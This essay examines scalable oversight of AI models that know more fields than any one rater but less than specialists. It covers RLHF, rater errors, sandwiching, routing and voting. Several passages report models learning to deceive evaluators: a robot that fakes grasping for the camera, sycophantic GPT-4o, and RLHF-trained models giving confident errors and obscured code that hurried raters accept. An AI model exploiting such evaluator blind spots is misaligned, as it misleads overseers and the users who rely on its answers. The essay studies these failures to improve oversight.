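# Overseeing AI systems that are broader but shallower than their human evaluators

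## What does it mean for a system to be broader but shallower than its evaluators?

An AI system is broader but shallower than its human evaluators when it has useful knowledge of more fields than any one of them, but in each field at least one of them knows more than it does. This is often true of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model will answer questions about capital gains tax, chest pain, and the load on a roof beam. A tax lawyer can check the tax answer properly, but she probably knows no more about chest pain than most people do, and may well know less than the model.

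The knowledge needed to check the model exists, but it is spread across many people. Overseeing such a system is mostly a problem of applying the right person's knowledge to each answer, which gives more reason for hope than overseeing a system that knows more than everybody. The problem matters because AI companies rely on human judgements both to decide what a model should learn and to find out whether it has learned it.

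### How raters' judgements train and test a model

The best-known way to train a model on the verdicts of raters, the people who judge its output, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. DeepMind (2017) reported that around 900 pieces of such feedback taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. Anybody can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but not everybody can tell whether a page of tax advice is good.

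Raters could make mistakes even when judging robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the company's account of the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Raters watching through that one camera approved, and the training rewarded the behavior. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual aid for the raters.

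The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to questions. They then show raters two answers to the same question, record which one each rater prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

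The usual link between scores and choices, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

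Suppose A is wrong but well written, B is correct but clumsy, and 60% of raters pick A. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points, and the optimiser pushes the model towards answers like it. Nobody compares either answer with the truth at any stage. Lambert notes that the answer a rater chooses is often incorrect and only better than the alternative on the screen. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point. The penalty limits how far training can push the model towards higher scores, but it doesn't distinguish persuasive errors from real improvements.

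A well-known case came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it congratulated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes such behaviour in part to preference data that can give too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Emmons described proofs that, when raters see only part of what a system did, under some conditions RLHF is certain to produce a system that inflates its apparent performance, goes out of its way to make an impression, or both. The proofs do not cover raters outside their field, who see the whole answer but cannot interpret it, though the two situations look similar enough for the worry to carry over. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* adds experimental evidence, reporting that raters' error rate on a question-answering task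 rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model had gone through RLHF.

Raters also test finished models. On the public site Arena, for instance, users see two answers from anonymous models and vote for one. Raters will probably miss the same errors in testing that they missed in training, so testing won't reveal them.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone for this kind of training. For mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, they now reward the model for passing the check. AI-generated data has also replaced much of what people used to write by hand. Lambert still considers people essential at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the right answers.

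### Breadth and depth, defined

For each field f, let m(f) be the model's competence and h(r, f) the competence of rater r, both on the same scale (say, the share of hard exam questions in that field each would get right). Call the whole group of available raters the pool. Then:

- The model is broader than every rater if, for each rater r, m(f) is greater than h(r, f) in more than half of the fields.
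- The model is shallower than the pool if, for each field f, some rater r has h(r, f) greater than m(f).

Both conditions can easily hold at once. Suppose a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer each score 90 in their own field and 30 in the other two, and a model scores 70 in all three. The model beats each person in two of the three fields but scores below the specialist in every field. This can't happen with fewer than three people. Each person beats the model in fewer than half of the fields, so two people can't outscore it in all of them.

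By contrast, in a field where m(f) is at least as high as h(r, f) for every r, reassigning raters won't find anyone who knows more than the model. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that probably makes moves top players could not reliably recognise as good. This is harmless in Go because the rules determine who won, but no such rules determine whether medical or legal advice is good. Models have already surpassed specialists in some fields, so whether a model is "shallower" depends on the field.

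Whether a system is broader but shallower than its evaluators depends on how finely one divides the fields. A general practitioner may cover "medicine" well enough and still know less than the model about cardiac electrophysiology. It also depends on who is in the evaluator pool. If a company employs no Portuguese tax lawyer, its model may be deeper than its pool in Portuguese tax, even though many outside experts know more. Competence at answering is also only a proxy for what oversight needs, which is the ability to spot a bad answer. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is usually far easier than writing a good one, so a rater who knows less than the model can still catch some of its mistakes, though even a rater who knows more will miss some.

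Breadth and depth have slightly different meanings in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the "Levels of AGI" scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses depth for performance on particular tasks and breadth for generality across tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls current AIs narrower than well-educated people. This is consistent with calling AIs broader than their evaluators, because the paper compares them on ten basic cognitive abilities, including reading and mathematics, whereas the breadth that matters for oversight is the number of fields of knowledge.

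An idea very close to the definition above came up early, in the discussion under Cotra's post. Cotra had called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, potentially "narrowly superhuman" at health advice, meaning better than the people one might otherwise ask on Reddit. A commenter objected that the same argument would work for mechanics, chemistry or politics. On that view, GPT-3 knew more than the average person about a very wide range of things, but perhaps not more than the best person about any of them.

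### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, a term with two different definitions. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it to mean supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A broad but shallow model fits Amodei's definition when we consider the whole pool of evaluators, in which good judgement exists but is scarce. For an individual rater, the problem seems closer to Bowman's definition, because the model knows more than the rater on most questions.

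That second view carries a psychological risk. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't. With a broad model that belief is mostly true, so it is hard to persuade people out of the habit. The same paper points out that people most want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce, but they need human judgement to be confident that the help is any good.

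If nobody available can judge a model's answers, nobody can tell whether a method for overseeing it works. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" to get around this problem. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get reliable work out of the model by any means except consulting experts or using anything experts have written for the purpose. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts look at the result only after that, and in the full version that Bowman and colleagues describe, they compare it with what the model does under careful expert supervision. If the participants were fooled, the experts can see it, and the mistake has harmed nobody.

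In the comments, Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that experts be "completely and totally absent from the training process". The experiment is a rehearsal for a time when no expert knows better than the model, so a method that relies on experts would be no use then. Bowman and colleagues ran a small first trial with exam and reading questions.

A broad but shallow model is sandwiched in every field at once, meaning that it is more capable than the non-experts in the evaluator pool but less capable than the experts. Each evaluator is an expert in some fields and a non-expert in others. A cardiologist, for example, is the expert on heart disease and an ordinary participant on contract law. This makes the pool a good place to run sandwiching experiments, since it already includes the people who know the answers. Outside an experiment, there is no reason to exclude the experts, so anyone supervising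 such a model today can ask them.

Companies do seem to be asking experts to evaluate AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, but the hiring of human experts is easy to document. Mercor, a firm that recruits raters for AI work, took on 30,000 contractors in 2025 by its own count, according to Fortune (2026), and offered finance experts up to $150 an hour to grade work such as financial memos against detailed lists of criteria. By October 2026 the advertised rate for a civil rights attorney had reached $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that price, it matters a good deal whether the attorney is grading work in their own field.

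### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show the size of the effect. Questions are spread evenly across 20 fields, and the rater pool has the same number of specialists in each. Each rater knows only one field. The model gets 20% of its answers wrong in every field. A rater catches 90% of the wrong answers in their own field and 50% of those outside it. The example also makes the generous assumption that raters never reject a correct answer.

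Out of 1,000 answers, then, 200 are wrong. If a manager hands answers to raters at random, each answer has a 1 in 20 chance of landing with a specialist in its field, and the share of errors caught is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.52.

Raters catch 104 of the 200 errors and approve the other 96, so 9.6% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If every answer goes to the right specialist, raters catch 180 and approve 20, which is 2%. Sending answers to the people best placed to judge them is known as routing, and partial success at it gives results in between:

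| Answers that reach a specialist in their field | Errors caught | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (random) | 52% | 96 |
| 50% | 70% | 60 |
| 80% | 82% | 36 |
| 100% | 90% | 20 |

The improvement requires no extra judgements. In every row of the table, each answer has one rater, and the same people do the same amount of work.

These results depend mostly on the gap between the 90% of errors that raters catch in their own field and the 50% they catch outside it. If raters caught 80% of errors outside their field, random assignment would let through only 39 wrong answers per 1,000, and perfect routing would improve on that only modestly. If they caught 20%, random assignment would let through 153. The number of fields matters much less. With 100 fields instead of 20, the catch rate under random assignment falls from 52% to 50.4%. The assumption that nobody rejects a correct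 answer also makes raters look better outside their field than they are. Someone who judged every answer by tossing a coin would also catch half of the errors, but would reject half of the correct answers.

### Where the example is too kind

Unlike the questions in the example, real questions don't come labelled by field. A question about chest pain that began a week after a change of medication could belong to a cardiologist, a pharmacologist or a psychiatrist. Whoever assigns it needs to know a little about all three fields, and can still choose the wrong specialist. Specialists are also unevenly spread across fields, and the field with the most questions may have the fewest specialists.

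Some answers are beyond any one person's expertise. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that experts specialise more narrowly as problems get harder, and expect future models to take on questions too cross-disciplinary for any one human to verify. In the example, if an answer spans two fields and its error is equally likely to lie in either, a specialist in one of them catches 70% of such errors, well short of 90%. Sending the answer to both specialists should help, but two people with complementary knowledge may not check it as well as one person who has all of that knowledge. A commenter on Cotra's post compared the situation to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the owner knows the purpose of the deal and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter expected an owner who was also a lawyer to get a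 much better contract, and thought that centuries of practice had produced no good solution.

Specialists can also disagree with each other. The example fixes in advance which 200 answers are wrong, but nobody overseeing a real model has that list. If two specialists check the same wrong answer in their own field, and each has an independent 90% chance of catching it, they will disagree 18% of the time through ordinary mistakes alone. Specialists also disagree when their profession is divided over a treatment or the reading of a statute, and someone outside the field can't tell these disagreements from the ones caused by mistakes.

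## What do raters miss outside their field, and what does training make of it?

In the invented example above, raters caught 90% of wrong answers in their own field and 50% outside it. To get real figures, researchers usually have specialists and ordinary raters judge the same items. They assume the specialists' verdicts, called gold labels, are correct and count the wrong answers the ordinary raters missed.

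Most of these studies recruit their ordinary raters on crowdsourcing sites, so those raters differ from experts in more than knowledge. A crowd worker paid by the task knows less about medicine than a doctor does, but probably also works faster, cares less and has had less practice at rating. A cardiologist who judges a contract may lack only the legal knowledge. Crowd studies therefore probably exaggerate how badly a well-paid specialist does outside her own field. Still, missing knowledge alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that highly skilled non-specialists got only 34% of the four-option science questions in GPQA right, after more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Specialists got 65%, and guessing would get 25%.

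### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers have long compared the two groups, because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings to rank competing systems. For translations into English, the organisers often relied on crowd workers, who were fast and cheap. With quality controls, the crowd could be fairly consistent, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). However, raters can also be consistent because they all overlook the same mistake.

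In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues compared the crowd's ratings with assessments by professional translators. The translators marked the type and severity of each error in Chinese-to-English and English-to-German output from the 2020 competition, using a procedure called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The crowd's ratings correlated only weakly with the resulting scores, and the two groups ranked the competing systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, agreed with the translators' scores better than the crowd did.

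The translators' marks also showed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations, which the crowd's ratings had not shown. But professional translators' ratings didn't show it either when the researchers used a simpler procedure, so some of the apparent advantage of expertise comes from the procedure. A translator who has to point at each mistake will find some that a translator giving one overall score would miss.

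WMT later changed its rules to favor professional translators over crowd workers, but it is not entirely clear who does the rating now. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) names two standard procedures, MQM and the lighter Error Span Annotation (ESA). In ESA, raters mark errors without sorting them into types and then give a score from 0 to 100. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes the 2024 ESA raters as professional translators, while *Remedy* (2025) describes ESA ratings as crowdsourced.

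WMT's raters seem to leave many translation errors unmarked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares their ESA ratings with ratings that better-qualified people made by the same procedure. WMT's raters marked 0.65 errors per segment of text, and the better-qualified raters marked 3.34. Highly skilled translators using a more detailed procedure, called RATE, found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors those translators found. Two automatic error detectors did better, finding 33% to 44% of the errors in the RATE set.

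Differences in time spent, rather than skill, could explain most of this fivefold gap. The better-qualified raters spent 2.46 minutes where WMT's raters spent 34 seconds, and they marked about 1.4 errors per minute, compared with about 1.1 for WMT's raters. I would be surprised if time explained the whole gap, since raters find the obvious errors first, and one who looks for four times as long should expect to find fewer than four times as many. Separating the effects of time and skill would require slowing WMT's raters down to the other group's pace and counting again.

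Careful raters also differ from one another. The translators using RATE found 65% of the errors that the better-qualified ESA raters had marked, and the ESA raters found 52% of the errors in the RATE set. A count of what ordinary raters missed therefore depends heavily on whose marks are used as the gold labels.

### Dismissive replies that look kind

Most people would admit that they can't judge a translation from a language they don't read, but far fewer would admit that they can't tell whether a reply to an upset person is kind. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested the second kind of judgement on 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three specialists in communication and a varying number of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions about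 the replies, across four questionnaires.

The researchers measured inter-rater agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.58 between pairs of specialists and 0.33 between the specialists and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its full table of results supports 0.33.) The crowd's errors also leaned in one direction, with crowd workers giving higher average ratings than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions.

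The starkest result comes from 50 conversations that the researchers collected themselves. In 48% of the conversations where specialists found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker credited the same reply with validating the person's feelings or showing understanding. No two specialists split that way. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such rater, but each conversation had a median of three crowd workers, about the same as the number of specialists, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, the result rests on a small number of conversations, and the specialists agreed only moderately about *how* dismissive a reply was.

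One of the replies began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The specialists marked it as dismissive because it turns one person's trouble into something that happens to everybody. Of four crowd workers, one saw it as validation, one as an invitation to say more, one as a show of understanding, and one as dismissal.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers judged replies by the helper's apparent intentions, while the specialists judged them by the actual words. But they say the crowd workers may also have simply made less effort. On one of the questionnaires, the crowd workers had an hour of training and still fell short of the specialists, even on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not close the gap either, which suggests that majority voting may not close it.

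A more awkward objection concerns the questions that asked how far a reply would make the person seeking support *feel* understood or cared for. For one set of conversations, the researchers had that person's own answers, and the crowd came closer to them than the specialists did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues reply that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make them agree without either group being right. That is possible, but if the aim is for people to feel understood, it seems odd to overrule them on whether they did. The case for trusting the specialists is stronger on questions such as whether a reply gave unsolicited advice, where they agreed well with one another.

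In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people without medical expertise a mix of answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would often act on them. This is closer to the oversight problem than the empathy study is, because whether medical advice is sound doesn't depend on how it feels to the patient, and the participants couldn't tell whether it was.

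### Specialists in a hurry

The studies so far take the specialists' verdicts as the standard. The best-documented case of that standard failing is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built to test language models. Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the questions. The reviewers held graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own domains, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions in the second.

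These raters were therefore nominally in-field. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint of the same work, that reviewers were to look for questions with a precise and objectively correct answer. They did not have to verify the full accuracy of the answer's explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). The review combined human and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

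One of the disputed questions asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US standard as applying that limit only to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. Slides on a pharmacy regulator's website could easily give the impression that the hour applies to ampoules too. A doctorate in chemistry wouldn't help a reviewer much here. A reviewer with five minutes might well stop at the slides, but would probably open the standard if given half an hour.

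Phan and colleagues responded with their own check, in which reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the whole exam. They call this "expert disagreement" rather than error. Most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from different counting rules. If one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, which is closer to what FutureHouse did, the 18% rises to 25%, just outside FutureHouse's margin of error. Under either rule, roughly a fifth of the gold labels in these fields were open to serious dispute.

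Haste was part of the cause, and so were the incentives. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anybody whose question was accepted. A question qualified only if several leading language models got it wrong, which rewards obscurity. Another question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is "oganesson". Scientists have made only about five atoms of oganesson, and predictions suggest that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

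The rule that models had to get each question wrong may have done more damage than the money, because it selects for mistakes even when every contributor is honest. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Suppose 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. A model will rarely give the same wrong answer by accident, so nearly all of these would pass as "too hard for AI". They would then make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review, where reviewers had five minutes to find each mistake. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were presumably repeated tries at one question, but a modest error rate among submitted questions would still become a larger one among those that got past the models.

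*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave specialists more time in an audit of all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several language models tried each question eight times as a cross-check, and an internal team of experts made the final decision. Where a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections. The audit accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

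The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam was bad, because the audit also counted poor explanations and garbled notation as defects. Among the questions that failed the first stage, about half of the official answers were still valid. How often the auditors could reach a verdict varied sharply by field. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they usually could, and 37% and 38% of the answers in that failed group were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't tell, and marked between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers as uncertain.

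More time settled many doubtful questions, but 689, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain, and each of those is now tagged with the kind of specialist it needs. This is partly because the auditors chose to attempt repairs only in fields where they thought others could reproduce the verdict. Even so, they seem to have mainly lacked time in mathematics and biology, and the right specialists in much of the rest of the exam.

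Some repairs are debatable. In speculative decoding, a smaller model drafts words for a language model to accept or reject, which speeds up the language model. One question was how often a model would accept the drafts if it did both the drafting and the checking. The original answer was slightly less than always, because different operations on a graphics chip round numbers differently. The auditors changed this to exactly always, which is true of the algorithm, but an engineer who has seen it run could reasonably defend the original answer.

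The corrections raised the models' scores across the whole exam by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On the questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, and most other models rose by similar amounts. The audit used the models' own attempts as part of its evidence, so some corrections may have shifted towards answers that models tend to give, which would inflate the new scores. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that the original exam often marked correct answers as wrong. Such errors would do more harm in training than in a test, because a model rewarded according to that answer key would lose reward for correct answers.

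### What raters go by when they can't check

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is true still have to pick one, so they judge by how sure each answer sounds, how long and orderly it is, and whether it uses the right vocabulary. This is reasonable with human authors, because someone who writes fluently and at length about heart rhythm disorders has usually studied them. But a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so the same habit misleads raters.

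In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. The paper also offers early evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues examined human preference data that developers use for training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

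Both results are a few years old and the models in them are long out of date, but raters probably still have the same habits. Training can exploit those habits without anybody intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), cited above, is still the clearest demonstration. Its raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the model went through ordinary training on human feedback, the raters accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. The model had become no better at either task. On the programming problems, it wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests a hurried rater would think of.

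Raters aren't the only source of error, because a reward model trained on their choices can add its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models gave the higher score to the version with more of that feature more than 60% of the time. Across the features studied, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36).

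A reward model can therefore rely on a cue that its raters, taken together, mildly disliked. A plausible reason is that correctness looks different in every field. Recognising a correct answer about tax requires knowledge of tax, whereas length and confidence look much the same in tax, cardiology and structural engineering. Length and confidence are therefore easier to learn as cues, and they work on more of the data.

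### What training makes of it

Suppose that a model can answer a certain question in two ways. One answer is correct but hedged, and the other is wrong but confident. Specialists in the field choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Other raters, who go by the tone, choose it 40% of the time. If a share s of the raters are specialists, the correct answer wins this share of the comparisons:

0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.5s.

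With 10% specialists, the correct answer wins 45% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the error higher, though only by about 0.20 points under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier. The two answers score equally at 20% specialists, where 0.4 + 0.5s equals 0.5.

A small lead can have a large effect once the optimiser gets to work. With the standard form of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best the optimiser can do is to multiply the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the model begins by giving the correct answer 80% of the time, that β is 0.1, and that these are the only two answers available:

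| Specialists among the raters | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Its lead in score | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 6% |
| 5% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 16% |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 97% |

The second row shows what random assignment would produce in the earlier example with 20 fields. A model that was right four times out of five before training is right about one time in six afterwards, while the developer would see its average reward go up. Real training usually stops well short of the mathematical optimum, so accuracy should fall by less than this, but it would still fall.

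Collecting more comparisons from the same mixture of raters makes the error more certain. If 10% of the raters are specialists, the correct answer has about a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck with 100 comparisons, and a chance below 0.1% with 1,000.

The number to worry about in all this is the 40%. If the other raters had no idea and tossed a coin, 10% specialists would be enough to give the correct answer 54% of the comparisons, and the reward model would rank the two answers correctly. Ignorance alone only makes the signal fainter. It takes raters who are wrong more often than chance to reverse it. If specialists choose the correct answer with probability p and the others with probability q, where q is below one half, the break-even share of specialists is

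(0.5 − q) / (p − q).

With p at 90%, a q of 45% calls for 11% specialists and a q of 30% calls for 33%.

On most questions, real raters almost certainly choose the correct answer at least half the time, because correct answers are often also clearer and many errors are obvious to anybody. The example describes cases in which the wrong answer sounds more convincing, and nobody seems to have measured how common those are in developers' training data.

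There is some evidence that training produces more of the errors that raters miss. In the question-answering experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the raters' accuracy was slightly above chance before training and below chance after it. Those raters judged single answers and were short of time, so their figures don't transfer directly to a lawyer comparing two answers about chest pain. If they did, non-specialists' accuracy (q) would have fallen from 57% to about 42% in one round of training. The developer would have needed no specialists to get the ranking right at the start, but by the next round about 17% of the raters would have had to be specialists.

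## Does adding raters help when few of them are specialists?

Taking the majority answer from several raters can correct one rater's mistake, and five crowd workers usually cost less than one cardiologist. But a vote can only draw on what the voters know, and on the errors that matter most here, most of them have the wrong idea.

### What a vote can do

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. A question has two possible answers. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes the next voter's no more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the result in modern form: if p is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For five voters, the chance that at least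 three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Suppose five laypeople, meaning raters judging outside their field, each independently have a probability p of being right. If p is 60%, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right 32% of the time, because the majority outvotes occasional correct answers just as it outvotes occasional mistakes. The table adds a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

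| Who votes | Laypeople right 60% of the time | Laypeople right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One layperson | 60% | 40% |
| Five laypeople | 68% | 32% |
| 101 laypeople | 98% | 2% |
| One specialist | 90% | 90% |
| One specialist and four laypeople | 79% | 49% |

The bottom row is the worrying one. Less competent members lower a group's average competence but also help cancel individual errors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either effect can be larger. In this example, the specialist does better alone, even when the laypeople are right more often than not. It would take about 40 independent laypeople, each right 60% of the time, to match her accuracy, and no number would be enough if each were right only 40% of the time.

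Voting also worsens the training problem from the previous section. In that example, with 10% specialists, the correct answer won 45% of comparisons. If the developer collects five verdicts on each comparison and keeps only the majority verdict, the correct answer wins 41%, and the confident error's lead in score grows from 0.20 points to 0.38. Under the same assumptions, the trained model gives the correct answer about 8% of the time instead of 35%.

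### How many laypeople equal one specialist?

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to count how many non-experts it takes to match one expert. The researchers collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. The researchers averaged the scores of one to ten workers and checked how many workers were needed for the average to agree with the experts as well as a single expert did.

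On average, it took four workers to match an individual expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short. The expert standard was sometimes low, since an individual expert's scores for anger had a correlation of only 0.46 with those of the other experts.

Majority votes of ten workers did well on several other tasks. They were 89.7% accurate on whether one sentence follows from another, where experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time, and 94% accurate on which of two events came first. On whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country, the workers disagreed with the gold label in one of 177 cases. In that case the gold label was wrong, because it classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

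The figure of four is not a safe guide for medical or legal answers. Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn, and anyone who reads English knows roughly what an angry headline looks like. The workers had the relevant knowledge but applied it carelessly or idiosyncratically, and averaging removes that kind of error.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count on recent models' answers. The study of empathic replies by Kumar and colleagues suggests the opposite, since averaging the ratings of several crowd workers did not close the gap with the specialists. A larger study of fact-checking found that voting helped, but much less than expected from Condorcet's arithmetic.

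### Why the gain is smaller than the theorem predicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study mainly about combining human and AI judgements, 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini. The researchers had screened the raters for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. With five independent raters who were each 75.1% accurate on every sentence, majority voting would have raised accuracy to about 90%, so it achieved a little over a third of that gain in the study.

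One explanation is that raters make the same errors. If the top search result for a claim is misleading, all five raters may read it and reach the same wrong verdict. Even raters who never speak to each other share evidence, training and habits of thought, including the very common tendency, described above, to trust a confident tone.

Statisticians measure the loss with the correlation between raters' errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when everyone errs on exactly the same items. The average of n votes with correlation ρ between each pair is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number of raters:

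n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Eleven raters with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 independent ones. As the number of raters grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here, so a thousand raters would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. The 40 laypeople who could match a specialist would be equivalent to about three.

The other explanation is that some sentences are harder than others. Suppose raters are right seven times in eight on three-quarters of the sentences, and three times in eight on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75%, and even if their errors on any given sentence are independent, a majority of five is right 80.7% of the time. That is very close to what Jain and colleagues found, although many other mixtures would fit too. In this mixture, adding more raters would eventually lower accuracy. A majority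 of 101 would be back down to 75%, because it would be right on nearly all the easy sentences and wrong on nearly all the hard ones.

The two explanations overlap, because raters' errors also coincide on a sentence that is hard for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension in general terms. Voters' errors may look independent among questions with the same shared evidence, but sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then the typical voter is right less than half the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

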